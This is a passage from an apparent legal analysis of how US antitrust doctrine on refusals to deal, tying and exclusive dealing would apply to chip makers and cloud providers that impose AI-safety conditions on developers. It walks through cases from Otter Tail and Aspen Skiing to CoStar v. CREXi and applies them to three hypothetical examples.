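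In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Otter Tail had violated section 2. No engineering problem prevented it from supplying the towns, and the trial court had found that it refused solely to protect its monopoly. Otter Tail pointed out that its contracts with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that sold power in the region, barred it from carrying power to these towns. The Court replied that government contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act. A chip maker would probably get the same reply if it defended its safety terms on the ground that an agency had signed a contract containing them.

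The remedy was manageable because an existing regulator, the Federal Power Commission, had to approve the terms of supply. Otter Tail had to supply the towns only if the rates covered its costs. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought antitrust law made little sense here, since each town would have a single electricity supplier whoever won.

The Supreme Court went further in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). Ski Co. had come to own three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth, Highlands. In nearly every season from 1962, the competitors had sold a joint six-day ticket and split the revenue according to where people skied. Highlands' share ranged from 13.2% to 18.5% in the four seasons to 1977. Ski Co. then insisted on a fixed percentage. Highlands accepted 15% for a season, and the next year Ski Co. offered 12.5%. One of Ski Co.'s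 directors later told a Highlands official that he had wanted to make an offer Highlands could not accept.

Highlands turned it down, and the joint ticket ended. Highlands then tried to assemble its own package by buying Ski Co.'s daily tickets at full retail price, but Ski Co. would not sell them. One of its officials explained that "we will not support our competition." When Highlands gave its customers vouchers for Ski Co.'s mountains, backed by money in a local bank, Ski Co. refused those too. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the trial judge tripled as antitrust law requires. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict.

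The Court's reasoning is now known as the profit-sacrifice inference. Accepting the vouchers would have cost Ski Co. nothing and brought in money immediately, so the jury could conclude that Ski Co. refused them because it expected to gain later from a weaker competitor. The inference depends on the refusal having no ordinary business reason, so the Court examined the reasons Ski Co. had offered. Ski Co. complained that coupons were cumbersome, but it accepted coupons at other resorts. It also said that it did not want to be associated with Highlands' skiing services, which it considered inferior. The Court answered that skiers could judge quality for themselves, and that Ski Co. admitted associating with products it considered inferior in other markets. A chip maker that turned away a careless developer to protect its own reputation would similarly have to explain why it kept supplying any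 others that were equally careless.

### Why the Supreme Court stopped there

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, which had been the local telephone monopoly in New York, to lease parts of its network to new competitors. In late 1999 those competitors complained that Verizon was leaving their customers' orders unfilled. Regulators investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to its competitors. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon under section 2.

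The Supreme Court threw out the claim in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 liability and gave three ways in which Verizon's conduct differed:

- Ski Co. had cooperated with Highlands voluntarily for years, presumably because it was profitable. Verizon dealt with its competitors only because a statute forced it to, so its reluctance revealed nothing about its motives.
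- Ski Co. refused to sell even at its own retail price, which suggested that it hoped to charge more once Highlands was weaker. Verizon was reluctant to sell at a low, cost-based price under the statute, as almost any company would be.
- Ski Co. already sold lift tickets to the public, and Otter Tail already carried power for other customers. Verizon's competitors wanted pieces of its internal network that it had never marketed to anyone, and it had to build new systems just to provide them.

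The Court also gave reasons for keeping the exception narrow. A firm that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. A judge who orders a firm to deal must set the price, quantity and other terms, which courts do badly. Forcing competitors to negotiate may also help them collude. The Court added that telephone regulators were already policing Verizon effectively, so an antitrust suit would achieve little.

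That last point would help a chip maker less. Export rules control where advanced chips go, but no US agency requires chip makers to treat developers fairly, and the Court said in *Trinko* that the benefits of antitrust are worth its disadvantages where regulation does not serve the same function. The worry about investment also seems weaker when the plaintiff is a developer who offers to pay the market price for an ordinary chip, though the worry about judges setting terms remains just as strong.

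In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot avoid *Trinko* merely by alleging a "price squeeze", in which a supplier raises its wholesale price and lowers its retail price until its competitors have no margin left. AT&T controlled most of the lines connecting homes to the telephone network in its region. Independent internet providers leased capacity from it and competed with its own internet service. According to Davis Polk (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had required AT&T, as a condition of a merger, to supply them at no more than its own retail price. The providers alleged a price squeeze and lost 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pacific Bell Telephone Co., dba AT&T California v. linkLine Communications*. WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* explains that such a plaintiff must now prove either that antitrust law required the firm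 to supply it wholesale, or that the firm's retail prices were unlawfully low.

A cloud provider with its own models could squeeze a developer in the same way, by charging it high rents while selling its own models cheaply. Under *linkLine* the developer would have to prove one of the same two things. Defence lawyers sometimes extend this reasoning to argue that a firm free to refuse to deal must be free to set any terms it likes, but that argument conflicts with *Lorain Journal* and *CREXi v. CoStar* when the terms restrict a buyer's dealings with the supplier's rivals.

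### Where the appeals courts disagree

The Supreme Court has not returned to the subject since *linkLine*, and some federal appeals courts (circuits) apply the exception more strictly than others.

The Tenth Circuit adopted the strictest version in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013). In the 1990s Microsoft shared certain programming interfaces with outside software companies and then withdrew them. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, could still write programs for Windows 95, but the work took longer. According to Justia's *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013), the jury deadlocked and the trial judge then ruled for Microsoft. The Tenth Circuit upheld that ruling in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. The court required evidence that Microsoft had given up short-term profits in a way that would have been irrational if it did not harm competition.

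Gorsuch also held that a court must consider the profits of the whole company. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) explains that Novell could not win by showing that Microsoft lost money on operating systems if Microsoft gained more elsewhere. The American Antitrust Institute, which asked the full court to rehear the case, objected that this excuses a refusal that is immediately profitable in another market, even if the company has no legitimate reason for it. This objection is serious for AI because a cloud provider that suspended a rival developer might win some of that developer's customers within weeks, and under *Novell* those sales would count as evidence that it had not sacrificed profits.

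In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, made it easier for refusal-to-deal claims to survive early dismissal. Comcast ran regional exchanges through which cable companies sold local advertising together. For years it let Viamedia take part as an agent for smaller cable companies. It then shut Viamedia out and told those companies that they could return if they hired Comcast as their agent. The trial judge dismissed the refusal-to-deal claim because Comcast might have had a legitimate reason. The appeals court reinstated the claim, holding that a plaintiff need not rule out every possible reason in its complaint, before it has seen the defendant's documents. The court also revived a tying claim based on the same facts.

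The dispute between Duke Energy and NTE, a power company that needed Duke's lines to reach customers in the Carolinas, came closer to a jury trial. *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey, 2026) describes how the two companies competed to supply the city of Fayetteville, which Duke kept as a customer by offering it a discount. NTE then stopped work on a new power plant and suspended its payments for connecting the plant to Duke's lines. Duke cancelled the connection agreement and sued. NTE responded that the discount, the cancellation and the lawsuit were parts of one campaign to keep a monopoly.

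The trial judge tested the three acts separately and found nothing unlawful in any of them. In August 2024 the Fourth Circuit, which covers the Carolinas, overturned that ruling, holding that the judge should have considered the conduct as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal on January 12, 2026. Duke settled on private terms on March 6, just before trial, when it reportedly faced more than half a billion dollars in tripled damages. Ostoyich and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, argue that the Fourth Circuit's approach contradicts *linkLine*, where the Supreme Court said that "two wrong claims do not make one that is right." They read the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case as tacit approval of the Fourth Circuit. That seems too strong, because the Supreme Court declines most cases and sets no precedent by doing so.

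Four days before the Supreme Court turned Duke away, the Ninth Circuit decided *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026). AliveCor had developed an Apple Watch feature that detected irregular heartbeats from heart-rate figures that Apple's exercise software calculated. In 2018 Apple adopted a more accurate method and stopped sharing the old figures with outside developers. AliveCor's feature no longer worked properly, and around the same time Apple released its own irregular-rhythm feature. AliveCor had evidence of internal discussions in which Apple recognized that changing the calculations could harm competitors' features.

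The court ruled for Apple anyway. AliveCor called the change an abusive product redesign, but the judges held that Apple had stopped supplying a competitor with data, and that the rules on refusals applied whatever the label. They noted that Apple had never sold the data as a product. AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied, so the court did not have to decide how much profit a company must sacrifice.

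Some of this disagreement comes from the stage each case had reached. *Viamedia* was about what a complaint must contain, whereas Novell had already presented its evidence to a jury. The Ninth Circuit also cited the Fourth Circuit's *Duke Energy* opinion with approval for the point that courts should apply a category's specific test when the conduct fits that category. But the courts do differ on how much a plaintiff can gain by combining allegations. A developer suspended on safety grounds would probably also object to the provider's prices and its handling of confidential test results, and would rather have a jury consider everything together.

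Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all based in the Ninth Circuit, so its rulings matter most in practice. Unless its contract names a court, a developer could sue elsewhere, because antitrust plaintiffs can generally sue a company wherever it does business.

### Essential facilities

Under the essential-facilities doctrine in American case law, a monopolist must give competitors reasonable access to a facility they need to compete. The doctrine seems to fit compute, which developers sometimes describe as something nobody in AI can do without.

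The Department of Justice traces the essential facilities doctrine to a 1912 case about a group of railroads that controlled the facilities for crossing the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let the group continue if it admitted other railroads or served them on nearly equal terms. Lower courts later extended the idea to single firms. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court noted that the railroads had acted together, which is more suspicious than one firm acting alone, and that the remedy was simple: letting outsiders join on equal terms. It said it had never recognized the doctrine for a single firm and saw no need to recognize or reject it.

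The Ninth Circuit does recognize the essential facilities doctrine. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused access, and that providing access is feasible. The facility must also be unavailable from anyone else. AliveCor's claim failed because Apple's own heart-rhythm feature did not use the disputed data, so the data could not be essential for competing with it. Apple also shared the data that its feature did use. AliveCor said that it could make only a worse product with this shared data, but the court held that the doctrine does not entitle a competitor to whatever it needs to make the best product it can.

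A developer refused by Nvidia would struggle to meet these conditions because Google's chips are an alternative, even if switching to them would be slow and expensive. Compute from a particular cloud provider is easier to replace, at least before a developer has built its systems around it. The doctrine adds little to *Aspen Skiing*, though it might help if one chip design became so superior that no developer could compete without it and the chip maker also sold models that ran on it.

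### Whether the refused developer is a rival

In all these cases the defendant refused to help a competitor, or a company about to become one. A monopolist that turns away an ordinary customer loses a sale and is no closer to keeping its monopoly. In example A, a developer that fails the chip maker's safety condition may suffer badly, but it does not make chips, so refusing to supply it has little effect on competition in the chip market. Section 2 protects competition in a market, and the developer would have trouble identifying a market in which the refusal harmed competition.

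A plaintiff might argue that a refusal to supply harms competition in AI models, where Nvidia competes with its customers by publishing models of its own. In a 1927 case that the Department of Justice describes, Kodak opened its own photography shops and then refused independent retailers their usual trade discount. The Supreme Court let a jury decide whether Kodak was illegally maintaining its monopoly. But the Court noted in *Trinko* that a claim of using power in one market to gain another requires a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market, and Nvidia is far from that in AI models.

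Nvidia's financial interest in OpenAI makes this less clear-cut. A developer could argue that Nvidia refused to supply it to protect that investment. The leading cases offer little guidance here because their defendants ran the competing businesses themselves. At a minimum, the developer would have to show that OpenAI was close to a monopoly.

The same difficulty arose in the best-known case of a cloud provider cutting off a customer over harmful content. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon Web Services suspended the social network Parler, saying it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler did not compete with Amazon. It sued the next day under section 1 rather than section 2, claiming that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a competitor of Parler's and a larger Amazon customer. It also claimed breach of contract and interference with its business.

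Ten days later a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler had produced no real evidence of an agreement between Amazon and Twitter. It complained that Amazon tolerated similar posts on Twitter, but Amazon did not yet host Twitter's feed, so it had nothing to suspend. The judge also thought the contract probably allowed immediate suspension. This was a preliminary ruling about who was likely to win. Parler dropped the federal case that March and sued in state court. The judge did not consider monopolization, because Parler had not pleaded it. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a monopolist may do to a rival, though it is good evidence that a provider can suspend a customer quickly under a well-drafted contract.

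### New customers and existing ones

Cutting off an existing customer is riskier than never supplying it, because a history of voluntary sales suggests the sales were profitable. In *Competition And Monopoly*, the Department of Justice argued that courts should give this history little weight, because an efficient arrangement can become inefficient and a firm may avoid dealing with a rival if it fears it can never stop. The argument is sensible, but courts still follow *Aspen Skiing*.

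A supplier therefore does better to announce its safety condition before the first sale. If it later cuts off a buyer for breaking the condition, it can argue that it is enforcing the original terms. A condition that appears years later, and that only one competitor fails, looks more like Ski Co.'s 12.5% offer. Ski Co. chose a figure it expected Highlands to reject, so the offer was in substance a refusal. A provider could likewise refuse a rival by setting a safety test it knew the rival's models would fail.

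Treating all rivals alike also helps a supplier's defense. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit considered Qualcomm's decision to stop licensing its patents to competing makers of mobile chips and to license only phone manufacturers. The court found no duty to deal, partly because Qualcomm had changed its policy to earn more from licensing, and partly because it treated all competing chip makers the same way. In *Aspen Skiing*, by contrast, Ski Co. would sell lift tickets to anyone except Highlands.

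### Chips on general sale and the problem of shortage

Chips and rented computing power are similar in type to the product in *Aspen Skiing*. Companies already sell them, so a court would not have to invent the product, as it would have in *Trinko*. It could take the price from contracts with similar customers, a method that some experts suggested to the Department of Justice. Help from a chip maker's engineers or early access to an unreleased design is closer to Verizon's internal network, or to the figures that Apple shared but never sold.

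A chip shortage weakens the comparison with *Aspen Skiing*. Ski Co.'s lifts could carry Highlands' customers at no extra cost, so it clearly lost money each time it refused them. A chip maker with more orders than chips can refuse one developer and sell the same chips to another at the same price without sacrificing profit. A judge who ordered it to supply the first developer would also be taking chips from another customer, which is close to the central planning the Supreme Court warned against in *Trinko*. Even in *Otter Tail*, the Supreme Court said the trial judge should take seriously any evidence that supplying the towns would damage the company's service to its other customers. If compute becomes plentiful, refusals will start to cost suppliers money, and plaintiffs will find the profit-sacrifice inference easier to use.

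The inference also fits sincere safety refusals poorly. A supplier with spare chips gives up profit when it turns away a paying developer because it fears what the developer will build, and a plaintiff could present that loss as evidence of a plan to exclude. The supplier would reply that it refused because it feared an accident, but that reply works only if courts accept safety as a reason for refusing.

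Example B comes closest to *Aspen Skiing*. The cloud provider and the developer compete in AI models. The provider has voluntarily rented capacity to the developer and sells the same capacity to the public, and the developer is willing to pay the usual rate. If the provider suspends the developer over its safety test results and leaves the machines idle, the developer can make every argument Highlands made. If the provider gives the machines to another customer, or uses them to train its own next model, it can answer that it lost nothing.

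The developer's larger obstacle is proving that the cloud provider has monopoly power. If it proved that, it would have a credible claim in the Seventh Circuit and possibly in the Fourth, where a jury could also consider what the provider did with the test results. Under *Novell*, the claim would probably fail if the provider's own model business gained enough from the suspension to cover the lost rent.

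## Selling on conditions under US law

A monopolist that could lawfully refuse to sell to a customer can still break the law through the conditions it puts on a sale. The riskiest conditions stop the customer from buying from the monopolist's rivals. Most safety conditions concern how the buyer runs its own business and seldom raise an antitrust problem. But a safety condition that never mentions rivals can still keep buyers away from one, and courts look at what a condition does in practice.

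### Why a condition can be worse than a refusal

In October 1948 the radio station WEOL began broadcasting from studios in Lorain and Elyria, Ohio. Lorain's only daily newspaper, the *Journal*, reached 99% of the city's families and had almost no competition for local advertising. It told merchants that it would end their advertising contracts if they also advertised on the radio. Its staff monitored WEOL's programmes to find out who advertised there, and the paper took those merchants back only after they had left the station. Many merchants stopped advertising on the radio or dropped their plans to start.

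The government sued, and the newspaper relied on the *Colgate* rule that a seller may choose its customers. In *United States v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1950), District Judge Freed answered that the newspaper could select its advertisers "for good reason or without reason" but could not pursue a monopoly by requiring them to avoid a competitor. The Supreme Court agreed in *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), adding that the government did not have to show that the attempt to monopolize had succeeded.

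The threat worked because newspaper and radio advertising served partly different needs, so merchants could not fully replace the newspaper with radio. If the *Journal* had refused a merchant's advertisements unconditionally, the merchant would have had more reason to try WEOL, but the newspaper's condition took business away from the station. AI developers could be in the same position as the merchants, since a developer might depend on Nvidia for most of its training and still want to buy some chips from AMD.

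Courts can also remedy a condition more easily than a refusal to deal. A judge can strike the condition and leave the price and quantity to the parties, which avoids the central planning that worried the Supreme Court in *Trinko*. The American Antitrust Institute (2022) argued in a brief that conditional dealing does not raise the same policy concerns as refusals to deal.

The newspaper claimed to be acting for the merchants' benefit. It said it wanted them to give radio a fair trial by using it exclusively, and that it was preserving the Lorain market for them. Freed believed neither explanation and pointed out that merchants in neighbouring towns were using the station to attract business. A chip maker that claimed to be protecting developers from insecure hardware could expect similar disbelief if it objected only to a competitor's hardware.

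*Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023) involved a similar dispute. Johns Manville was the only American maker of calcium silicate, an insulation for hot industrial pipes. When Chase began selling an imported version, Johns Manville allegedly warned distributors that they could lose their supply if they bought from Chase. The district court ruled for Johns Manville without a trial, but the Tenth Circuit revived the monopolization claim. The Tenth Circuit had set the strictest appeals court test for refusals to deal in *Novell*, but it evidently did not think the test covered threats to customers who bought from a rival.

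### Rules that apply only on the supplier's own system

Facebook once let outside developers connect their apps to its network through software tools called Facebook Platform. In 2011 it barred apps that ran on Facebook itself, such as games and quizzes, from linking to or promoting apps on competing social networks. In 2013 it barred developers from using Facebook Platform, without its permission, to promote products that replicated Facebook's core services or to send user data to those products.

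In December 2020, the FTC and a coalition of 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam each sued Facebook over these rules and its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial judge in Washington rejected both plaintiffs' claims about the rules. After the FTC amended its complaint, only its challenge to the purchases went ahead.

The states appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). They compared the 2011 rule to the newspaper's policy in *Lorain Journal*. The court replied that the newspaper had punished merchants for advertising elsewhere, whereas Facebook had limited only what an app did while it ran on Facebook, leaving developers free to write apps for any competing network. The states had also failed to allege that the rule shut Facebook's competitors out of much of the market. They had not said, for example, what fraction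 of developers it discouraged or how much competitors needed apps that connected several networks.

The court treated the 2013 rule as a refusal to help competitors, and so applied *Trinko*. The Justice Department, supporting the states, argued that such a policy differs from a refusal to deal. The judges disagreed because a competitor cut off from Facebook Platform was in the same position as any other competitor that a monopolist refuses to supply.

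A compute supplier therefore faces less legal risk if its conditions apply only to its own chips or servers. A cloud provider could forbid customers to run untested models on its machines. If it also dropped customers who ran those models on a competing cloud, its conduct would be closer to the newspaper's.

### Contracts that are exclusive in practice

CoStar runs LoopNet, an online marketplace where brokers list commercial property. Its younger competitor CREXi alleged that CoStar held about 90% of the listing market and used its contracts to keep brokers from listing anywhere else. The contracts did not explicitly forbid listing elsewhere, and they described CoStar's right to use brokers' data as non-exclusive. But they barred brokers from using LoopNet's content with any other listing service and, according to CREXi, required brokers to treat even their own listings as LoopNet's proprietary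 information. Three brokers said they could not work with CREXi because they thought it would conflict with their CoStar contracts.

The trial judge dismissed CREXi's antitrust claims, and the Ninth Circuit revived them. Judge Johnstone (2025), in *CoStar Group v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange*, explained that the rules on refusals to deal did not apply because CREXi was complaining that CoStar stopped brokers from dealing with CREXi. He wrote that a contract can be exclusive without an explicit exclusivity clause if specific terms have that effect in practice.

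Many brokers used CoStar's software to display listings on their own websites. CREXi also alleged that CoStar used technical barriers to block only its competitors from reading those listings, and did not tell the brokers. The court held that this could be anticompetitive too, partly because it deceived CoStar's own customers. A chip maker might face a similar claim if its monitoring software secretly stopped working properly whenever a data centre installed another company's chips.

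This ruling decided only that CREXi's complaint was good enough to proceed. CREXi still has to prove its allegations, and CoStar may offer justifications.

CoStar asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 25-667). Its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* argued that more than 500 brokers used both services, and that three brokers' misreading of a contract should not be enough to start an expensive lawsuit. This objection is reasonable and may well help CoStar at trial, because the brokers' use of both services is good evidence that CoStar's contracts left room for a competitor. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition supporting CoStar, argued that the Tenth and D.C. Circuits would have rejected the case as a disguised refusal-to-deal claim, while the Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits let plaintiffs escape *Trinko* by relabelling their claims. CREXi (2026) denied that the courts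 disagreed.

On March 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Must Face CREXi’s Revived Monopoly Claim as Justices Pass* (2026). It gave no reasons, so it did not approve the Ninth Circuit's reasoning or resolve the alleged split. The Ninth Circuit's decision still binds federal trial courts in the western states.

The appeals courts probably disagree less than Chamber of Progress suggested. *Chase* came from the Tenth Circuit, and Johnstone quoted *Novell* to distinguish refusing to deal with a competitor from stopping customers from dealing with one. Even Chamber of Progress conceded that a supplier loses its freedom to set terms once it tries to "control conduct off its platform." CoStar and CREXi mostly disagreed about whether CoStar had done this. CREXi said it wanted brokers' own listings, and CoStar said CREXi really wanted CoStar's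 software.

### Hovenkamp's two kinds of refusal

In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, Hovenkamp (2022) argues that courts are too lenient towards some refusals that do the same damage as an unlawful condition. He imagines a company whose satellites provide the only fast internet service in rural areas. In a "primary" refusal, the company won't let other companies use its satellites to sell a competing internet service. In a "secondary" refusal, it starts an internet telephone service and blocks rival telephone services from its network.

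A court order to share its satellites with competing internet services would take away much of the company's reward for building them. Hovenkamp compares this to making a drug company license its patent to competitors, and would leave such cases to patent law and regulation. If the court instead ordered the company to carry other telephone services, the company would keep its satellite monopoly and would only be stopped from gaining a second one. Hovenkamp thinks plaintiffs should be able to challenge these secondary refusals as they would challenge tying, by showing that the refusal shut competitors out of an appreciable part of the second market.

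Current law applies a very demanding test to unconditional refusals to deal with an actual or potential competitor. That test does not cover a supplier that turns away ordinary customers unless they accept a condition. Hovenkamp lists conditional refusals to deal with non-competitors among the single-firm conduct that antitrust law already treats as he proposes. A developer that only buys chips is a non-competitor, so a chip maker that refused to supply the developer because it also bought AMD chips could not rely on the demanding test.

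No court has adopted his proposal, which would help most when a cloud provider competes with its customers in AI models. He acknowledges that it would also create practical difficulties that ordinary tying cases lack, because a judge may have to supervise how the supplier treats a competitor.

### Sorting safety conditions

The legal test for a safety condition depends mainly on what the condition restrains.

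| What the condition restrains | Example | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own conduct | The buyer must publish a safety framework | Does it harm competition at all? |
| The buyer's dealings with the supplier's rivals | The buyer must not install chips from another maker | Is it unlawful exclusive dealing? |
| The buyer's choice of a second product | The buyer must install the supplier's monitoring software | Is it unlawful tying? |

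A term that restrains only the buyer's own conduct may be expensive or unfair, but it takes no sales from the supplier's rivals. It may help them, because a developer that dislikes the term has a reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia's reported limit on cloud companies' sales to Chinese customers is also this kind of term, because those customers are not competing chip makers. Courts have judged restrictions on a dealer's customers and territories under the rule of reason since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977).

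**Exclusive dealing.** A plaintiff must show an exclusive agreement that forecloses competition in a substantial share of the market. Johnstone described foreclosure as substantial when rivals cannot gain a solid foothold. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a power company to buy all the coal for one plant from a single supplier for 20 years because the contract covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit said that a section 1 claim usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50% of the market, and that a monopolist might violate section 2 with less.

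Exclusive contracts can be good for competition, for example when a guaranteed customer lets a supplier build a new factory. Courts are also less likely to object to contracts that buyers can end quickly, but a short contract does not help the supplier much if buyers are afraid to leave. Johnstone cites *McWane v. FTC* (2015), in which a maker of pipe fittings told distributors to buy all their domestic fittings from it or lose their rebates and their access to its supply. The Eleventh Circuit held that the programme was exclusive even though it was short-term and voluntary. During a chip shortage, the risk of losing a place in the queue for new chips could be a similar threat.

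Nvidia's agreement to guarantee payments for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio is an exclusive deal in AI hardware, although it has nothing to do with safety. Exclusivity at one site, even a very large one, probably forecloses too little of the market to be unlawful. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if Nvidia had similar agreements covering many sites.

**Tying.** A plaintiff usually has to prove that the seller offers two separate products, that it sells the first only to buyers who take the second, that it has enough market power over the first to force that choice, and that the tie affects a substantial volume of sales of the second. The standard case is *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), in which a Louisiana hospital required its surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthesiologists. The Supreme Court held that surgery and anaesthesia were separate products, even though nobody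 wants anaesthesia without surgery, because patients and surgeons could want to choose the anaesthesiologist themselves. The hospital still won because it lacked the power to force patients to accept the tie, since 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals.

In *Eastman Kodak* (1992), the case about photocopier repairs, the Supreme Court added that parts and repair work can be separate products if enough customers want to buy them separately. Kodak had allegedly sold parts to some machine owners only if they agreed not to use independent repair firms. A seller can therefore tie two products by forbidding the buyer to get the second from anyone else.

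Courts call tying illegal per se when a plaintiff proves these elements, but they have been reluctant to apply the per se rule to software. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit applied the rule of reason to the combination of Windows and Microsoft's web browser, because adding new functions to platform software can produce benefits. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to Apple's App Store in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023). A supplier that imposes safety terms may also have a defence even if the plaintiff proves a tie.

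### Why the Clayton Act covers chips but not the cloud

Section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914 separately restricts exclusive dealing and tying by forbidding the sale or lease of goods on condition that the buyer not use a competitor's goods, if the effect "may be" to substantially lessen competition. The plaintiff does not have to prove monopoly power, and because the statute covers effects that "may" occur, a court can act on a probable effect before the harm happens. Courts now assess foreclosure in much the same way under the Clayton and Sherman Acts, so the Clayton Act helps plaintiffs less than its wording suggests.

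Section 3 of the Clayton Act covers only "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities", which plainly include chips. A cloud provider sells the use of its computers as a service, so section 3 does not cover its contracts, and a plaintiff challenging them must rely on the Sherman Act. A customer that rented whole servers might argue that it was leasing machinery, but that argument looks weak if the provider keeps and operates the servers.

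The product that the buyer must avoid also has to be a commodity. A condition against installing a competitor's chips would meet this requirement, but a condition against renting from a particular cloud would not. Monitoring software is harder to classify, especially when the buyer receives only a licence. Section 3 also covers only goods for use or resale in the United States, so it would not apply to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, which concerns neoclouds abroad, even if the requirement discouraged them from buying other chips.

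### The three examples

In example A, a chip maker fills large orders only for buyers that publish a safety framework and allow location verification. Both requirements restrain the buyer's own conduct. The framework covers everything the buyer does, including work on other companies' chips, so this condition reaches further than Facebook's 2011 rule. But it does not make other companies' chips less attractive, and the buyer can purchase as many of them as it likes. An exclusive-dealing claim would fail because there is no exclusive agreement.

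Example B is less straightforward because the buyer is also a competitor. The cloud provider demands a rival developer's safety test results and may suspend the developer if it objects to the results. The developer can still use other clouds and doesn't have to buy a second product. Under *New York v. Meta*, a court would probably treat a suspension as an ordinary refusal to deal with a competitor, so the developer would have to satisfy *Aspen Skiing* after all. Under Hovenkamp's proposal, the suspension would instead be a secondary refusal, because the provider would be using its position in cloud computing to affect competition in AI models. The developer would still have to show appreciable foreclosure in AI models, which would be easier if the provider had suspended several developers.

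The provider in example B would take a much greater risk if it applied its safety rule to ordinary business customers. Suppose it told banks and hospitals that it would close their accounts if they used any AI model, on any cloud, whose developer had not given it test results. The provider's own models would pass automatically. Customers would have to choose between their cloud provider and a rival developer's models, much as Lorain's merchants had to choose between the newspaper and the radio. The provider could still win if it lacked market power, and no large cloud provider clearly has enough today.

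Example C, in which a chip maker requires every buyer to run its monitoring software, is a potential tie. The software and the chips are probably separate products if data-centre operators already buy monitoring tools from other companies. The chip maker would argue that it sells a single product, a chip with built-in security. That argument would be more convincing if the monitoring depended on chip features that no outside software could use.

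Even if the products are separate, the tie may not harm sellers of monitoring software. The Supreme Court noted in *Jefferson Parish* that competition does not suffer when a seller forces buyers to take something they would not have bought from anyone. Many developers might never have paid for safety monitoring, in which case no other software company loses a sale. A free monitoring agent like Nvidia's, which only reads data and can presumably run alongside other tools, also leaves buyers largely able to use a competitor's software. The chip maker in example C would have a weaker case if it charged for closed software and turned away a buyer whose existing tools did the same job, because that buyer would have little reason to keep paying for those tools.

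### How a neutral term can exclude rivals

The location requirement in example A does not harm other chip makers as long as it covers only the chips the buyer gets from this supplier. But a data centre could keep verified chips in one hall and run a dangerous project on unverified chips next door, so the supplier might reasonably require proof of the identity and location of every AI chip on the site.

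That term does not name any competitor, and a buyer could comply with it by using any chip that passed the test. But if the test accepts only a cryptographic signature in the supplier's own format, which AMD's and Google's chips cannot produce, the buyer has to remove those chips or lose its supply. The term then works as a ban on buying from competitors, and under *CoStar v. CREXi* a court would look past its neutral wording. If a data-centre operator wrote that it had cancelled an AMD order because of the verification rule, that message would be better evidence than the three brokers' statements, because the operator would have read the contract correctly.

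A court could also consider how the supplier treats its own older products. Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, cannot provide the cryptographic proof that its newer chips can. If a supplier with similar products let buyers keep its older chips on the site but made them remove a competitor's chips for lacking the same feature, the court would have good reason to doubt that the rule was about safety.

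A rule can also become exclusive after the buyer has accepted it. The supplier might begin with a test that any modern chip can pass and later update it to require a feature that only the supplier's next generation of chips has. The contract's wording would stay the same, but a buyer with chips from several makers would now be in breach.

A plaintiff would still have to prove substantial foreclosure. If only a few sites accepted the rule, other chip makers could sell to everyone else. If the hyperscalers refused it, most of the world's AI computing capacity would stay open to competitors. Substantial foreclosure would be much easier to prove if a supplier with Nvidia's market share put the rule in every contract. In *CoStar v. CREXi*, the court inferred substantial foreclosure at the pleading stage from just two allegations, that CoStar held a monopoly and that its terms applied to every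 broker that used its services.

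## Safety as a defence under US law

A dominant supplier needs a safety defence only after a plaintiff has shown that the supplier's condition harms competition. A verification rule might do so if it forced AMD's or Google's chips out of a data centre.

US courts accept safety as a justification for a supplier's condition if the condition makes the product better or more trusted, if safety really was the reason for it, and if no less restrictive rule would have worked. They reject the argument that people would be safer with less competition. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits neither category well, because most of the people it protects buy nothing from the supplier. It would probably not count as a defence on its own, though no court has decided such a case.

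### The four steps in *Microsoft*

Most courts organize a section 2 case in the way the D.C. Circuit did in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001):

1. The plaintiff must prove that the monopolist's conduct harmed the competitive process, and through it consumers. Harm to one competitor is not enough.
2. The monopolist may then offer a "procompetitive justification", such as greater efficiency or a product that appeals more to consumers. The reason must be genuine.
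3. The plaintiff may rebut that reason, for example by showing that it is false.
4. If the reason survives, the plaintiff must prove that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

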